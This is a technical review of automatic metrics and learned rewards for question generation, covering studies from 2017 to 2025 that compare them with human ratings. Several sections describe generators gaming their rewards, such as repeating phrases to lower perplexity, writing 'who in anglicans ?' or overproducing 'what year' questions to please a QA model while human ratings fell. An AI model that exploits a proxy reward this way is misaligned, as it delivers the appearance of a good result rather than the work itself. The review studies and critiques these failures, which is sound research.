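In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) had already compared 21 automatic metrics with human ratings on a related task, generating text from structured data. Three systems produced 2,460 short texts about restaurants and hotels, and three crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 6 for informativeness, naturalness and quality. Novikova and colleagues computed Spearman correlations between the metrics and the median ratings, separately for each system and dataset. The strongest correlation was 0.33, for the number of words per sentence. The best word-overlap metric, a version of BLEU that counts single words, reached 0.30.

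Rater noise explains only part of the low correlation of 0.33. The raters' intraclass correlation was 0.45. If that figure describes single ratings, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.71, which would still allow a correlation of up to about 0.84.

The correlations also depended on text quality. Word-based metrics correlated with human ratings at 0.3 to 0.5 for texts with low informativeness ratings (1 or 2), but barely reached 0.2 for average and good texts. Low ratings made up no more than 7% of the data, so the overall figures mostly reflect the range where the metrics worked worst. One system wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", where the reference was "the donatello has internet". The median human rating was the highest on a six-point scale, while the word-overlap metrics averaged 1.4 on the same scale.

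Novikova and colleagues found the metrics more useful for comparing whole systems. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) likewise reports low correlations for single sentences. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) compares systems entered in a shared challenge and reports that all correlations between word-overlap metrics and human ratings of quality and naturalness were below 0.2.

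Novikova and colleagues also tried measures of grammar and readability that need no reference text. They warned that a system could easily manipulate these measures by writing grammatical, readable text unrelated to its input.

### A metric for answerability

Nema and Khapra (2018) studied answerability in *Towards a Better Metric for Evaluating Question Generation Systems*. If the reference is "Who was the director of Titanic?", the fragment "director of Titanic?" is clear enough to answer, but "Who was the director of?" is not. Yet BLEU with n-grams of up to three words gives the answerable fragment 36.8 and the unanswerable one 81.9.

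Nema and Khapra took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), WikiMovies (questions about a film database) and VQA (questions about images). They damaged each question in one of four ways, by removing function words such as "the" and "of", removing names, removing other content words, or changing the question word. Two annotators then rated each question from 1 (all the important information is missing) to 5 (all of it is present).

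The annotators did not see the passage or image, because in a trial they had used it to fill in words missing from the questions and had marked incomplete questions as answerable. The ratings therefore measure whether a question is complete. A complete question could get a 5 even if the passage did not contain the answer.

Nema and Khapra's metric compares the damaged question with the original for each of four types of word: names, other content words, question words and function words. For type $i$, let $c_i$ be the number of matching words, $l_i$ the number in the damaged question and $r_i$ the number in the original. With weights $w_i$ that add up to 1,

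$$P = \sum_i w_i \frac{c_i}{l_i}, \qquad R = \sum_i w_i \frac{c_i}{r_i}, \qquad A = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The final score mixes this answerability score $A$ with an existing metric, for example

$$\text{Q-BLEU} = \delta A + (1-\delta)\,\text{BLEU}.$$

They fitted the weights and $\delta$ to 300 rated questions per dataset and tested the result on the rest. These are the figures for the version of BLEU that counts single words:

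| | SQuAD | WikiMovies | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of names | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Weight of other content words | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Weight of question words | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Weight of function words | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Pearson's $r$ with ratings, BLEU | 0.17 | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| Pearson's $r$ with ratings, Q-BLEU | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Pearson's $r$ between annotators | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

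If a missing type of word counts as zero, the WikiMovies weights give an $A$ of 0.87 for "director of Titanic?" and 0.44 for "Who was the director of?", which reverses BLEU's order.

The low correlations for BLEU are partly due to how Nema and Khapra damaged the questions. Removing every function word lowers BLEU a lot but often leaves a question understandable, while removing one name lowers BLEU only a little but often makes the question hard to understand. A real generator makes a different mix of mistakes, so the correlation on its output could be higher or lower. Nema and Khapra had considered using real output, but annotators found 200 questions from an existing system too poor for a systematic study.

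The improvement on SQuAD, the dataset closest to question generation from documents, is small. The question "When did begin working for the Continental Edison Company?" is missing the name Tesla. Its human score was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its Q-BLEU score was 0.84.

Nema and Khapra also trained question-answering systems on the damaged questions. On WikiMovies, the kinds of damage with higher Q-BLEU scores always produced better systems. On SQuAD, removing names gave the lowest Q-BLEU of the four kinds of damage but produced the best system. Q-BLEU still needs a reference question, so it cannot recognise a good question about a different fact. *Automatic Answerability Evaluation for Question Generation* (2023) is one of the later attempts to score answerability without a reference.

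### Rewards without a reference

In *Machine Comprehension by Text-to-Text Neural Question Generation*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2017) removed the reference question from the reward and used separate scores for fluency and answerability instead.

The fluency reward comes from a language model trained on more than 80,000 human questions. For a question $Y$ with words $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it is the negative perplexity

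$$R_{\text{LM}}(Y) = -2^{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}.$$

Perplexity is low when the language model assigns each word a high probability given the words before it. For answerability, a question-answering system takes the generated question and the passage and selects an answer. The reward is that answer's F1 score, which measures its word overlap with the answer the generator was supposed to ask about. The score is 1 for an exact match and 0 if no words match.

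A generator chooses words one after another, so there is no smooth path from the reward back to its parameters. Policy-gradient training avoids this problem. In its simplest form, called REINFORCE, the update after each scored question changes the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{R(Y)-\mu}{\sigma}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(Y \mid D, A),$$

where $\pi_\theta(Y \mid D, A)$ is the probability of the question given document $D$ and answer $A$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the reward. A question that scores above the mean becomes more likely, and one that scores below it becomes less likely. Because the mean runs over many documents, a mediocre question about an easy passage can still get a positive update. Yuan and colleagues first trained the generator to reproduce human questions, and kept some of that training going alongside the policy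 gradient.

Both rewards went up as intended. Training on the answerability reward raised the question-answering score from 65.3 to 74.2, above the 70.5 that the same question-answering system scored on questions written by people. Yuan and colleagues suspected that the generator had learned to exploit the system. They had already blocked the most obvious trick, putting the answer into the question, but the generator often put the question word at the end, as in "in complexity theory, it is known as what?". This brings the question closer to the form of the source sentence and makes the answer easier to match. Perplexity rose from 176 to 301, so the questions also became less natural as measured by the other reward.

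Yuan and colleagues said that a human evaluation was under way, but their paper contains none, so it could not show whether a higher reward meant a better question.

### The test by Hosking and Riedel

Hosking and Riedel (2019) carried out this test in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*. They rebuilt Yuan and colleagues' generator and trained it on SQuAD, then trained it further on the language-model reward, the question-answering reward or a weighted combination of the two.

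They also tried a learned reward. A discriminator read a passage, an answer and a question, and the generator's reward was its estimate of the probability that a person had written the question. The discriminator stayed fixed in one version, but in the adversarial version it kept learning during the generator's training, so that the kinds of questions that had fooled it earlier would stop earning high rewards.

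Three workers rated 300 generated questions from 1 to 5 for fluency and for relevance to the passage and answer. In the table, a fall in perplexity is an improvement, and a dash marks models that the workers did not rate:

| Rewards used in further training | Change in question-answering score | Change in perplexity | Human fluency | Human relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 3.34 | 3.12 |
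| Language model | −3.7 | −13.4 | – | – |
| Question answering | +3.9 | +226 | – | – |
| Both | +2.0 | −16.3 | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| Both, with adversarial discriminator | +1.3 | −6.2 | 2.89 | 2.82 |
| Questions written by people | | | 4.67 | 4.72 |

Training on both rewards improved both automatic scores but lowered both human ratings. The adversarial discriminator did not help, even though the generator fooled it 10 percentage points more often than before. Hosking and Riedel concluded that the discriminator had not learned a useful difference between human and generated questions and had mostly added noise.

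One passage traces the beliefs of United Methodists to the writings of the church's founders, "especially john wesley and charles wesley (anglicans)". The two Wesleys are the intended answer, and the generators wrote:

| Rewards used in further training | Question |
|---|---|
| None | "which two methodist can be traced to the church 's founders ?" |
| Language model | "according to the writings of the church 's founders", again and again |
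| Question answering | "who in anglicans ?" |
| Both | "who are the writings of the church 's founders ?" |
| Fixed discriminator | "who founded the church 's founders ?" |

The repeated phrase can lower perplexity because perplexity is an average over words, and a language model often assigns a phrase a much higher probability when it has just appeared. Suppose each word has a probability of 1/100 in the first copy and 1/2 in the second. The perplexity is then 100 for one copy and $\sqrt{100 \times 2} \approx 14$ for the two together.

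The question-answering system can find the Wesleys from the question "who in anglicans ?" because "who" indicates that the answer is people and "anglicans" is right next to the answer in the passage. A reader who has only the question would not know what it meant.

### Why a score can reject bad questions without ranking good ones

Across all rated questions, the question-answering score correlated with human relevance ratings at 0.439, and the language-model score correlated with human fluency ratings at 0.355. Hosking and Riedel do not report inter-rater reliability, so the highest correlation either score could have reached is unknown. If the reliability of a single rater were 0.40, for example, the correlations corrected for rater unreliability would be 0.54 and 0.43.

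These are also only two of the possible correlations between rewards and human ratings. They don't show whether the question-answering score predicted fluency just as well, and the workers did not rate answerability, which is closer to what that score is supposed to measure. A year later, Xie and colleagues reported more of these correlations for their own rewards.

Hosking and Riedel's plots of scores against ratings are more informative than the coefficients. The automatic scores indicated fairly well whether a question would get the lowest human rating, but did not clearly separate the higher ratings. Good questions usually get high scores because they are grammatical and the question-answering system can answer them, but bad questions can get high scores too, so a high score is weak evidence that a question is good.

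An invented example shows why this matters more for training than for filtering. Suppose 50 of 100 generated questions are good, and a question-answering system correctly answers 45 of the good ones and 25 of the bad ones. Discarding every question it gets wrong leaves 70, of which 64% are good. That is a useful improvement over 50%, but the score doesn't distinguish the 45 good questions from the 25 bad ones.

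If the same score is used as a reward, a generator that wrote only good questions would receive an average of 0.90, while one that wrote only the kind of bad question that the system answers correctly would receive 1.00. Training therefore pushes the generator towards those bad questions if it can find them. Filtering cannot change what the generator writes. It only selects among the questions the generator already produces, and the worst exploits may be rare among those.

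For this reason Hosking and Riedel suggested generating more questions than needed and using the scores to filter or rerank them. They planned to study this but did not test it in the paper. Filtering seems safer given their plots, because reranking requires ordering the better questions, and the scores were weak there.

Zhang and Bansal tested a filter later the same year. They used the probability that a question-answering system gives to the intended answer, and removed generated questions below a threshold. They then trained another question-answering system on the remaining questions and measured its F1 score on human questions:

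| Minimum probability | Questions kept | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 120,000 | 67.9 |
| 0.2 | 84,000 | 71.7 |
| 0.4 | 69,000 | 72.5 |
| 0.6 | 55,000 | 70.5 |
| 0.8 | 40,000 | 66.5 |

Removing the worst questions helped considerably, but the strictest filter gave slightly worse results than no filter. This is consistent with a score that is most reliable for low-scoring questions, although the strictest filter also left less training data, which could also explain the decline. The test measures how useful the questions are as training data, which may not match how people would rate them.

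Zhang and Bansal also used the same probability as a reward. They knew that a generator could raise this reward by copying words in or near the answer, so they gave it less weight and relied more on imitation of human questions. They combined it with a reward for paraphrasing the reference question. In 300 comparisons, people preferred the resulting questions 160 times and the baseline's 131 times, with 9 ties. This result is more encouraging than Hosking and Riedel's, but a lead this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if people had no preference.

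Zhu and Hauff later compared nine rewards in one generator, again with most of the weight on imitation. Three students rated questions for 100 documents. No reward's correlation with any human rating exceeded 0.11. Training on a reward based on the probability of the intended answer still raised human-rated answerability from 0.67 to 0.72 and relevance from 2.32 to 2.39 out of 3. The reward that reached 0.11 measured the question-answering system's confidence in whatever answer it found, and training on it lowered answerability to 0.66. The reward that correlated best with the ratings was therefore not the best one to train on, although the differences are small, and a gain of 0.05 in answerability is only five questions in a hundred.

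## The 2020 correlation matrix for three question rewards

Hosking and Riedel published two correlations between rewards and human ratings. A year later, Xie and colleagues published a full matrix of such correlations. They built one reward each for fluency, relevance and answerability, trained question generators on these rewards separately and together, and had people rate the questions.

Xie and colleagues took their documents from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a dataset designed to be difficult. Yang, Qi and colleagues had asked crowdworkers to write questions that a reader can answer only by combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. For example, one question asks for the earlier band of a member of Mother Love Bone who died shortly before the release of the album "Apple". One paragraph identifies the singer, Andrew Wood, and another names his earlier band, Malfunkshun.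 Xie and colleagues used 90,440 of these questions for training and 6,072 for testing. Their generator received the document but no intended answer, which mattered for the answerability reward.

### How the rewards work

The fluency reward is the same negative perplexity that Yuan and colleagues used. Xie and colleagues computed it with BERT, a pretrained language model that they trained further on their dataset. The model's perplexity on held-out text was 8.85.

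For relevance, they trained another copy of BERT as a classifier that reads a document and a question and returns the probability $P_{\text{rel}}$ that the two belong together. The positive examples were the questions that people had written for each document. Xie and colleagues made three kinds of negative example:

- **Question swap**: a human question about a different document.
- **Entity swap between documents**: the right question, but with one name replaced by a name of the same type that does not occur in the document.
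- **Entity swap within a document**: the right question, but with one name replaced by another from the same document. This often produces a logical error, such as Shakespeare being written by a book.

Negative examples therefore outnumbered positive ones three to one. To compensate, Xie and colleagues used the focal loss

$$-\alpha_t(1-P_t)^{\lambda}\log P_t,$$

where $P_t$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label and $\alpha_t$ balances the two classes. The middle factor reduces the weight of easy examples. With $\lambda = 2$, for instance, it is 0.25 for an example at $P_t = 0.5$ but only 0.01 for one at $P_t = 0.9$. The finished classifier reached an F1 score of 91.16. The reward is

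$$R_{\text{rel}} = -\log(1-P_{\text{rel}}+\epsilon),$$

with a tiny $\epsilon$ that prevents the logarithm of zero.

The answerability reward uses SpanBERT, a relative of BERT that finds answers by marking where they start and end in a document. For each word $i$ it gives a probability $P^s(i)$ that the answer starts there and a probability $P^e(i)$ that it ends there. The reward takes the best pair of positions no further apart than a maximum length $l$:

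$$R_{\text{ans}} = -\log\!\Big(1-\max_{i\le j\le i+l}\sqrt{P^s(i)\,P^e(j)}+\epsilon\Big).$$

If the peaks are 0.95 and 0.90, their geometric mean is 0.92 and the reward is 2.59. If they are 0.30 and 0.40, the mean is 0.35 and the reward is 0.43. The formula measures SpanBERT's confidence in an answer. It cannot check whether that answer is right, because the generator does not write its questions to fit a particular answer.

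Like Yuan and colleagues, Xie and colleagues first trained the generator to reproduce human questions, then continued that training while adding policy-gradient updates for the rewards. The size of each update depended on how far the reward was above or below a fixed baseline, which replaced the running mean. The baseline was −10 for fluency, so any perplexity below 10 counted as good. For relevance and answerability it was $\log 2$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. In joint training, fluency had a weight of 0.2 and the other two rewards each had a weight of 1.

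The logarithms make these updates asymmetric. A question with a relevance probability of 0.99 gets a reward 3.91 above the baseline, while one with a probability of 0.01 gets a reward only 0.68 below it. Xie and colleagues chose this scaling because the generator samples more bad questions than good ones during training, and they wanted the good ones to count for more. But the scaling also makes false positives count for more. A bad question to which SpanBERT gives a probability of 0.99 has more than five times as much weight in the update as one it correctly gives 0.01. The fluency reward has the opposite asymmetry, since it can exceed its baseline by at most 9 but can fall below it without limit.

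### The questionnaire behind the ratings

For the human study, Xie and colleagues sampled 200 test documents and generated a question for each with five models: the basic generator, one model for each of the three rewards, and one for all three. Each of the 1,000 questions received ratings from three of six workers, who did not know which model had written it.

The workers did not pick numbers on a scale. To make the ratings less subjective, Xie and colleagues gave them a questionnaire and computed the scores from the answers:

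| Item | What the worker answered | Score derived from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the question readable? | If not, fluency is 1 and the other scores are missing |
| 2 | Which errors occur (repetition, incompleteness, ambiguous reference, incoherence and others)? | Fluency, 1–5 |
| 3 | Can the passage answer it? | Answerability, 0 or 1, and part of relevance |
| 4 | If not, why not (invalid question, name not in the passage, too little information, other)? | Rest of relevance, 1–3 |
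| 5 | Does it take reasoning to answer? | Complexity, 1–3 |

A count of errors is easier to reproduce than a general impression of fluency, but raters no longer judge relevance separately. No item covers whether the question concerns the document. The score depends on whether the passage answers the question and, if it doesn't, on the reason.

### The two matrices

The first matrix holds the Pearson correlations among the human ratings. Relevance correlated with fluency at 0.79 and with answerability at 0.67. Xie and colleagues call the remaining correlation, between fluency and answerability, relatively weak. The other two set a lower limit on it. For any three variables measured on the same items,

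$$r_{13} \ge r_{12}\,r_{23} - \sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{23}^2)},$$

which gives at least 0.07 here. If fluency and answerability were related only through relevance, the correlation would be $0.79 \times 0.67 = 0.53$.

In the second matrix, which compares rewards with human ratings, the relevance reward correlated strongly with all three ratings. The answerability reward correlated poorly with all three, including answerability. Its median was low whether or not people could answer the question from the passage. The fluency reward rose only slightly as human fluency ratings rose. The paper calls this unsatisfactory. The slides for Xie and colleagues' talk grade the relevance reward as good, the fluency reward as normal and the answerability reward as bad.

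By Campbell and Fiske's criteria, the relevance reward agrees with human ratings of relevance but barely distinguishes relevance from the other dimensions. Human ratings of relevance and fluency correlate at 0.79, so a reward that tracks one will usually track the other.

### Rewards and ratings after training

The following table puts the changes in the automatic rewards beside the human ratings:

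| Trained on | Fluency reward | Relevance reward | Answerability reward | Human fluency | Human relevance | Human answerability | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.98 | 2.77 | 0.67 | 11.8% |
| Fluency | +1.48 | +0.49 | +0.03 | 4.07 | 2.78 | 0.61 | 10.7% |
| Relevance | +1.06 | +0.61 | +0.04 | 4.24 | 2.83 | 0.70 | 4.4% |
| Answerability | +1.30 | +0.18 | +0.21 | 3.82 | 2.63 | 0.46 | 11.0% |
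| All three | +1.57 | +0.61 | +0.49 | 4.10 | 2.72 | 0.53 | 10.0% |

Every reward rose in all four trained models, but human ratings did not always improve. A developer who watched only the rewards would have wrongly concluded that every model had improved in all three respects. Training on the answerability reward raised that reward by 0.21, while the share of questions that people found answerable fell from 0.67 to 0.46. Raters also found the questions less fluent and less relevant. Training on the relevance reward raised all three ratings.

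The gains are much less certain than the loss. Xie and colleagues tested the automatic scores for statistical significance but reported no such tests for the human ratings. With nearly 200 readable questions per model, the standard error of a difference in answerability is about 0.05 if the three raters always agreed and about 0.03 if their errors were independent. The fall of 0.21 is at least four standard errors, but the rise from 0.67 to 0.70 could easily be due to chance. The clearest benefit of relevance training is the drop in unreadable questions from 11.8% to 4.4% (last column).

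That drop also accounts for nearly all of the fluency gain. If every unreadable question counts as a 1, the readable ones must average 4.38 for the basic generator and 4.39 for the relevance-trained model. Relevance training apparently prevented some unreadable questions without making the rest more grammatical. Fluency training slightly improved the readable questions, to an average of 4.44, but produced almost as many unreadable ones as the basic generator.

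The relevance reward rose by 0.61 both in the model trained on all three rewards and in the model trained on relevance alone. But human ratings of relevance fell to 2.72 for the first model and rose to 2.83 for the second. The first model's objective also included the poor answerability reward, whose effect on the questions outweighed that of the relevance reward. Even when a reward correlates well with human ratings, that correlation isn't enough to predict the result of combining it with other rewards.

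The joint model also had the best BLEU score for n-grams of up to four words, 15.41 against 13.46 for the basic generator. This was partly because the basic generator's score was lowered by its longer questions, which were 1.44 times as long as the human ones, compared with 1.13 times for the joint model. Raters also found the longer questions slightly more complex (1.59 against 1.52 out of 3).

Xie and colleagues conclude that word-overlap metrics in general do not follow human ratings. Their results support this for BLEU, whose ranking of the five models has a Spearman correlation of −0.2 with human answerability. But METEOR, another word-overlap metric, reaches 0.8 on the same comparison, and ROUGE-L, which scores the longest shared sequence of words, ranks the five models in the same order as their fluency ratings. Some of this agreement must be luck, because three of the ROUGE-L scores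 lie between 35.06 and 35.12 and there are only five models to rank. Still, the data are too limited to dismiss these two metrics.

### What the rewards missed

The answerability reward visibly went wrong. The share of questions asking "what year" rose from 11.2% in the basic generator's output to 45.0% after answerability training. One question with a high reward, from the jointly trained model, reads "The Worst Journey in The Worst Journey was born in what year ?" The passage mentions a book published in 1922, so SpanBERT has an obvious year to select as the answer. Another question asks when a county was founded and identifies it by "Terry's Store". The passage gives the county's founding date, but the shop it mentions is Weber's Store.

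Xie and colleagues suspect that SpanBERT learned this habit because many HotpotQA questions ask about dates, but the dataset offers little support for this. In a sample of 100 answers, Yang and colleagues counted 9 dates, compared with 30 people, 13 groups or organisations and 10 places. The share of dates in the whole dataset could be somewhat higher, but they are not the main kind of answer.

The form of the reward suggests another cause. SpanBERT's start and end probabilities each add up to 1 over the words of the document, even if the document contains no answer. If a passage mentions five people and one year, SpanBERT will divide the probability among several names when given a vague question about a person. An equally vague question about a year has only one candidate answer, so SpanBERT's confidence would be high. If this is right, a larger dataset with fewer date questions would not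 have fixed the problem.

The reward also gave low scores to good questions that required reasoning. One was about which country 8 Spruce Street and the original World Trade Center are in. The passage places the first in New York City and the second in New York City, United States, so a reader can answer easily, but SpanBERT has to connect the two. Such comparisons are common in the dataset because Yang and colleagues' collection procedure requested them about a quarter of the time. Training on the reward discourages the deep questions that the generator was supposed to write.

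Giving the generator an intended answer allows a stricter reward, under which a "what year" question earns nothing if the intended answer is a person. *Enhancing Question Generation through Diversity-Seeking Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Policy Decomposition* (Ren, Wang and Rafferty, 2025) uses the geometric mean of the probabilities of the intended answer's words as a reward. It also trains the generator to write questions with probabilities proportional to their rewards, so a type of question with twice the reward of another would become twice as likely, without replacing it entirely.

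Zhu and Hauff computed both kinds of answerability reward for the same questions and found that confidence in any answer and the probability of the intended answer correlated at only 0.01. Both scores come from the same question-answering system, so its general ability can't explain the low correlation. Xie and colleagues expected their reward to improve as question-answering systems got better at reasoning. Better reasoning would help with questions like the one about the two buildings, but a system that must always choose an answer could remain overconfident about years.

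The fluency reward penalized rare names. The jointly trained model wrote "Dan Smith was born in what year ? Dan Smith" and "Kenji Mizoguchi was born in what year ? Kenji Mizoguchi". Both questions repeat the name, but the first got a high reward and the second a low one. The fluency reward doesn't take the document into account, so its language model gives a rare name a low probability even when the document is about that person.

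The effect can reverse an update. Suppose eight of a question's ten words are ordinary, with a probability of 1/4 each. The perplexity is 4.8 if the other two words form a common name with a probability of 1/10 per word, and 19.1 if they form a rare name with a probability of 1/10,000 per word. With the baseline at 10, training makes the first question more likely and the second less likely, although their grammar is identical. The generator can avoid the penalty by leaving out rare names, but a question without its name is often impossible to answer. This might be one reason human answerability fell to 0.61 after fluency training, though a fall of that size could also be due to chance.

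The language model also could not detect errors in meaning. It gave a high fluency reward to "Eleven : A Music Company was born in what year ?", although companies are founded, not born.

The relevance classifier did better, probably because the errors that Xie and colleagues had created by swapping names resembled the generator's mistakes. It gave a low reward to a question asking whether Granly and Wafangdian are in the same country, since the passage does not mention Granly (Xie and colleagues call such names "ghost entities"). It also gave a low reward to a question about the man after whom Joseph Fourier was named, which reverses the passage's statement that a number was named after Fourier. These two errors correspond closely to the two kinds of entity swap in the classifier's training data.

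The classifier's main weakness also comes from its training data. Given a passage about the song "Sk8er Boi" and its singer, Avril Lavigne, the generator asked what year the singer was born. The passage doesn't include her birth year, but the classifier gave the question a high reward. None of the negative examples was made by asking for a missing detail about someone the document mentions, so the classifier had little opportunity to learn to recognize this error.

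### Does correlation with people predict improvement?

Xie and colleagues concluded from these results that a reward that correlates well with human judgement tends to improve the questions, so researchers should measure the correlation before they train. The three rewards fit this rule. Relevance ranked first on both correlation and result, fluency second, and answerability last. But three rewards can be ordered in only six ways, so the two rankings would match one time in six even if correlation predicted nothing.

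The timing of the measurement is a more serious problem. People rated questions from all five models, including those trained on the answerability reward. That training produces questions that get high rewards but that people dislike, which lowers the correlation. Xie and colleagues do not say which models' questions entered the matrix. If all of them did, the poor correlation is partly a result of the training whose outcome it is supposed to predict. A developer who follows their advice has only the basic generator's questions to test, and the same reward might correlate much better with human ratings of those. Reporting correlations for the basic generator alone would have shown whether it does.

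The shared questionnaire item also affects the matrix. Xie and colleagues don't spell out how they combined the items, but the natural rule seems to be that every answerable question automatically received the full 3 for relevance. Averaged over the five models, 59.4% of questions were answerable and relevance was 2.75. Under that rule, the unanswerable questions would have to average about 2.37 for relevance. If their individual ratings were all 2s and 3s, relevance and answerability would correlate at 0.71, and if they were all 1s and 3s, at 0.46. The published correlation of 0.67 lies between these limits, so the scoring rule could produce all of it even if raters didn't tend to see the two qualities as related.

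Under the same rule, the effect of answerability training on relevance comes mostly from the fall in answerability. The basic generator's unanswerable questions average 2.30 for relevance, 0.70 below its answerable ones. When the share of answerable questions falls by 0.21, relevance should fall by $0.21 \times 0.70 \approx 0.15$, and it actually fell by 0.14. The drop in relevance is therefore not separate evidence against the answerability reward. For relevance training, the same calculation explains only 0.02 of the 0.06 gain. The rest would have to come from unanswerable questions having milder faults, for example because fewer of them contain ghost entities.

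This overlap weakens the claim that the relevance reward tracks three separate qualities, but it can't explain why that reward did better than the answerability reward, because both were compared with the same ratings. If anything, the overlap should have helped a good answerability reward, since it would have correlated with relevance too.

Leaving out unreadable questions made the relevance reward look less useful than it was. An unreadable question cannot be answered, so for a developer it belongs with the failures. Counting it as one changes the shares of answerable questions as follows:

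| Trained on | Answerable, readable questions only | Answerable, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Fluency | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Relevance | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Answerability | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| All three | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The gain from relevance training grows from 0.03 to 0.08, and the loss from answerability training remains large at 0.18. These figures slightly strengthen the conclusion on this point.

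The missing scores are harder to interpret for the matrix. Excluding unreadable questions removes the worst items and probably lowers the correlations through range restriction. If Xie and colleagues instead gave unreadable questions the lowest mark on each scale, the correlations would rise. About 9.6% of questions were unreadable. If the ratings of the readable ones were unrelated, with a variance of 0.5 for fluency and 0.3 for relevance, the filled-in marks alone would make fluency correlate at about 0.58 with relevance and 0.29 with answerability. This resembles the published pattern of a high correlation with relevance and a weak one with answerability. The resemblance doesn't prove that they filled the gaps, but it gives reason to suspect that the 0.79 is inflated.

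Xie and colleagues report no inter-rater reliability, so the highest correlation any reward could have reached is unknown. This affects the comparison between rewards less than the individual coefficients, because noise in the human ratings lowers every correlation with the same rating by the same factor. The relevance reward correlated strongly with the answerability ratings, so those ratings cannot have been mostly noise, and noise is a poor explanation for the answerability reward's weak result. But it is impossible to tell how much of the fluency reward's weak result came from the reward and how much from raters disagreeing about errors.

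### The same rewards on another dataset

Zhu and Hauff trained versions of all three rewards on SQuAD, which mostly contains simpler questions than HotpotQA. They rated syntax instead of fluency and published every correlation. The changes are relative to their generator without a reward, with syntax and relevance rated from 1 to 3 and answerability as 0 or 1:

| Reward | Correlation with syntax | Correlation with relevance | Correlation with answerability | Change in syntax | Change in relevance | Change in answerability |
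|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| Answerability | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.01 |

The relevance reward, which helped in the HotpotQA study, lowered all three ratings here. The answerability reward lowered the answerability rating only slightly. So the finding that relevance rewards help and answerability rewards harm does not carry over to this second dataset.

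The reversal is partly due to how raters defined relevance. Zhu and Hauff's generator received an intended answer, and raters counted a question as fully relevant only if it fitted that answer. The classifier received only the passage and the question. It scored "what is the dose of the drug ?" at 99.97 out of 100 because the passage discusses drugs and doses, but raters gave the question the lowest relevance rating because it had nothing to do with the intended answer. Training on rewards also had less room to raise the classifier scores, which already averaged 85 out of 100 beforehand.

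The rule about correlation has somewhat better support than the finding about relevance. As the rule predicts, the reward with negative correlations gave the worst results for syntax and answerability. Zhu and Hauff tested nine rewards, which allows a broader check. The correlation between a reward's agreement with human answerability ratings and the change in answerability after training is 0.50. Without the relevance reward it drops to 0.16, so most of the relationship depends on one reward. The changes are also small and each model was rated on only 100 documents, so noise would hide part of any real relationship. The two studies give reasonable grounds for rejecting a reward that correlates negatively with human ratings, but much weaker grounds for choosing between rewards that correlate slightly.

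The rewards in both studies came from models trained on other tasks, such as predicting words, spotting swapped names and finding answers, not on human ratings of generated questions. In 2026, *IntelliAsk* took the more direct approach of training a reward model on such ratings, after leading language models had predicted its annotators' ratings poorly and been expensive to run.

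## Larger rated test sets for question metrics, 2022 to 2024

Xie and colleagues tested rewards on ratings they had collected themselves, as did Zhu and Hauff, but the two groups used different definitions and got conflicting results. Between 2022 and 2024, other researchers developed metrics that need no reference question and then compared many metrics on the same rated questions.

### Three metrics without a reference question

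Mohammadshahi, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *RQUGE*, score a question by answering it and grading the answer. A question-answering model reads the passage $D$ and the question $q$ and writes an answer $\hat a$. A second model, trained on human ratings of answers, compares $\hat a$ with the intended answer $a^*$ and returns a score from 1 to 5:

$$\hat a = \text{QA}(q, D), \qquad \text{RQUGE} = S(q, \hat a, a^*, D).$$

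One example passage describes Warsaw as having some of the best medical facilities in East-Central Europe and as the home of a children's health institute. The reference question asks where the facilities are. A question asking where the institute is has the same answer, so it gets the full RQUGE score, but its BLEU score is only 0.07. Changing "East-Central" to "West-Central" in the reference question makes it wrong, and the changed question gets the lowest RQUGE score but a BLEU score of 0.80.

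Three volunteers rated 600 questions from two generators on three datasets. RQUGE's Pearson correlation with their answerability ratings was 0.60, against 0.37 for the best earlier metric. RQUGE's correlation was 0.78 on one dataset but 0.40 on MS-MARCO, which has longer answers and was not part of the question-answering model's training data. Its overall Spearman correlation was 0.44. Pearson can exceed Spearman when a metric separates a few very bad questions from the rest but orders the rest poorly.

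Ji, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *QAScore*, use the language model RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. They hide one word $w$ of the intended answer at a time, and RoBERTa predicts it from the passage, the question and the rest of the answer:

$$\text{QAScore}(q) = \sum_{w \in a^*} \log p(w \mid D, q, a^*_{\setminus w}).$$

Crowdworkers rated questions written by ten generators and by people. Across these eleven sources, average QAScore correlated with average human rating at 0.864. METEOR, the best of the other metrics, reached 0.801, but only across the ten generators, because it needs the human questions as references. QAScore's correlation across the same ten, calculated from the published averages, is 0.84. There are too few sources to tell which metric is better, since a 95% interval around 0.864 runs from about 0.55 to 0.96.

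For single questions, however, *Reference-based Metrics Disprove Themselves in Question Generation* (Nguyen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of only 0.01 between QAScore and answerability. QAScore's formula may explain this. The passage usually contains the answer, so RoBERTa can often fill in the missing word without using the question. The sum also gives longer answers lower scores, whatever the question is. Averaging over the same documents cancels these effects when sources are compared, but they remain in single scores. *CUS-QA* (2025) reports a smaller gap for a language model that graded answers. Its scores correlated with human judgement above 0.95 between systems in most conditions, but at around 0.6 to 0.8 for single answers.

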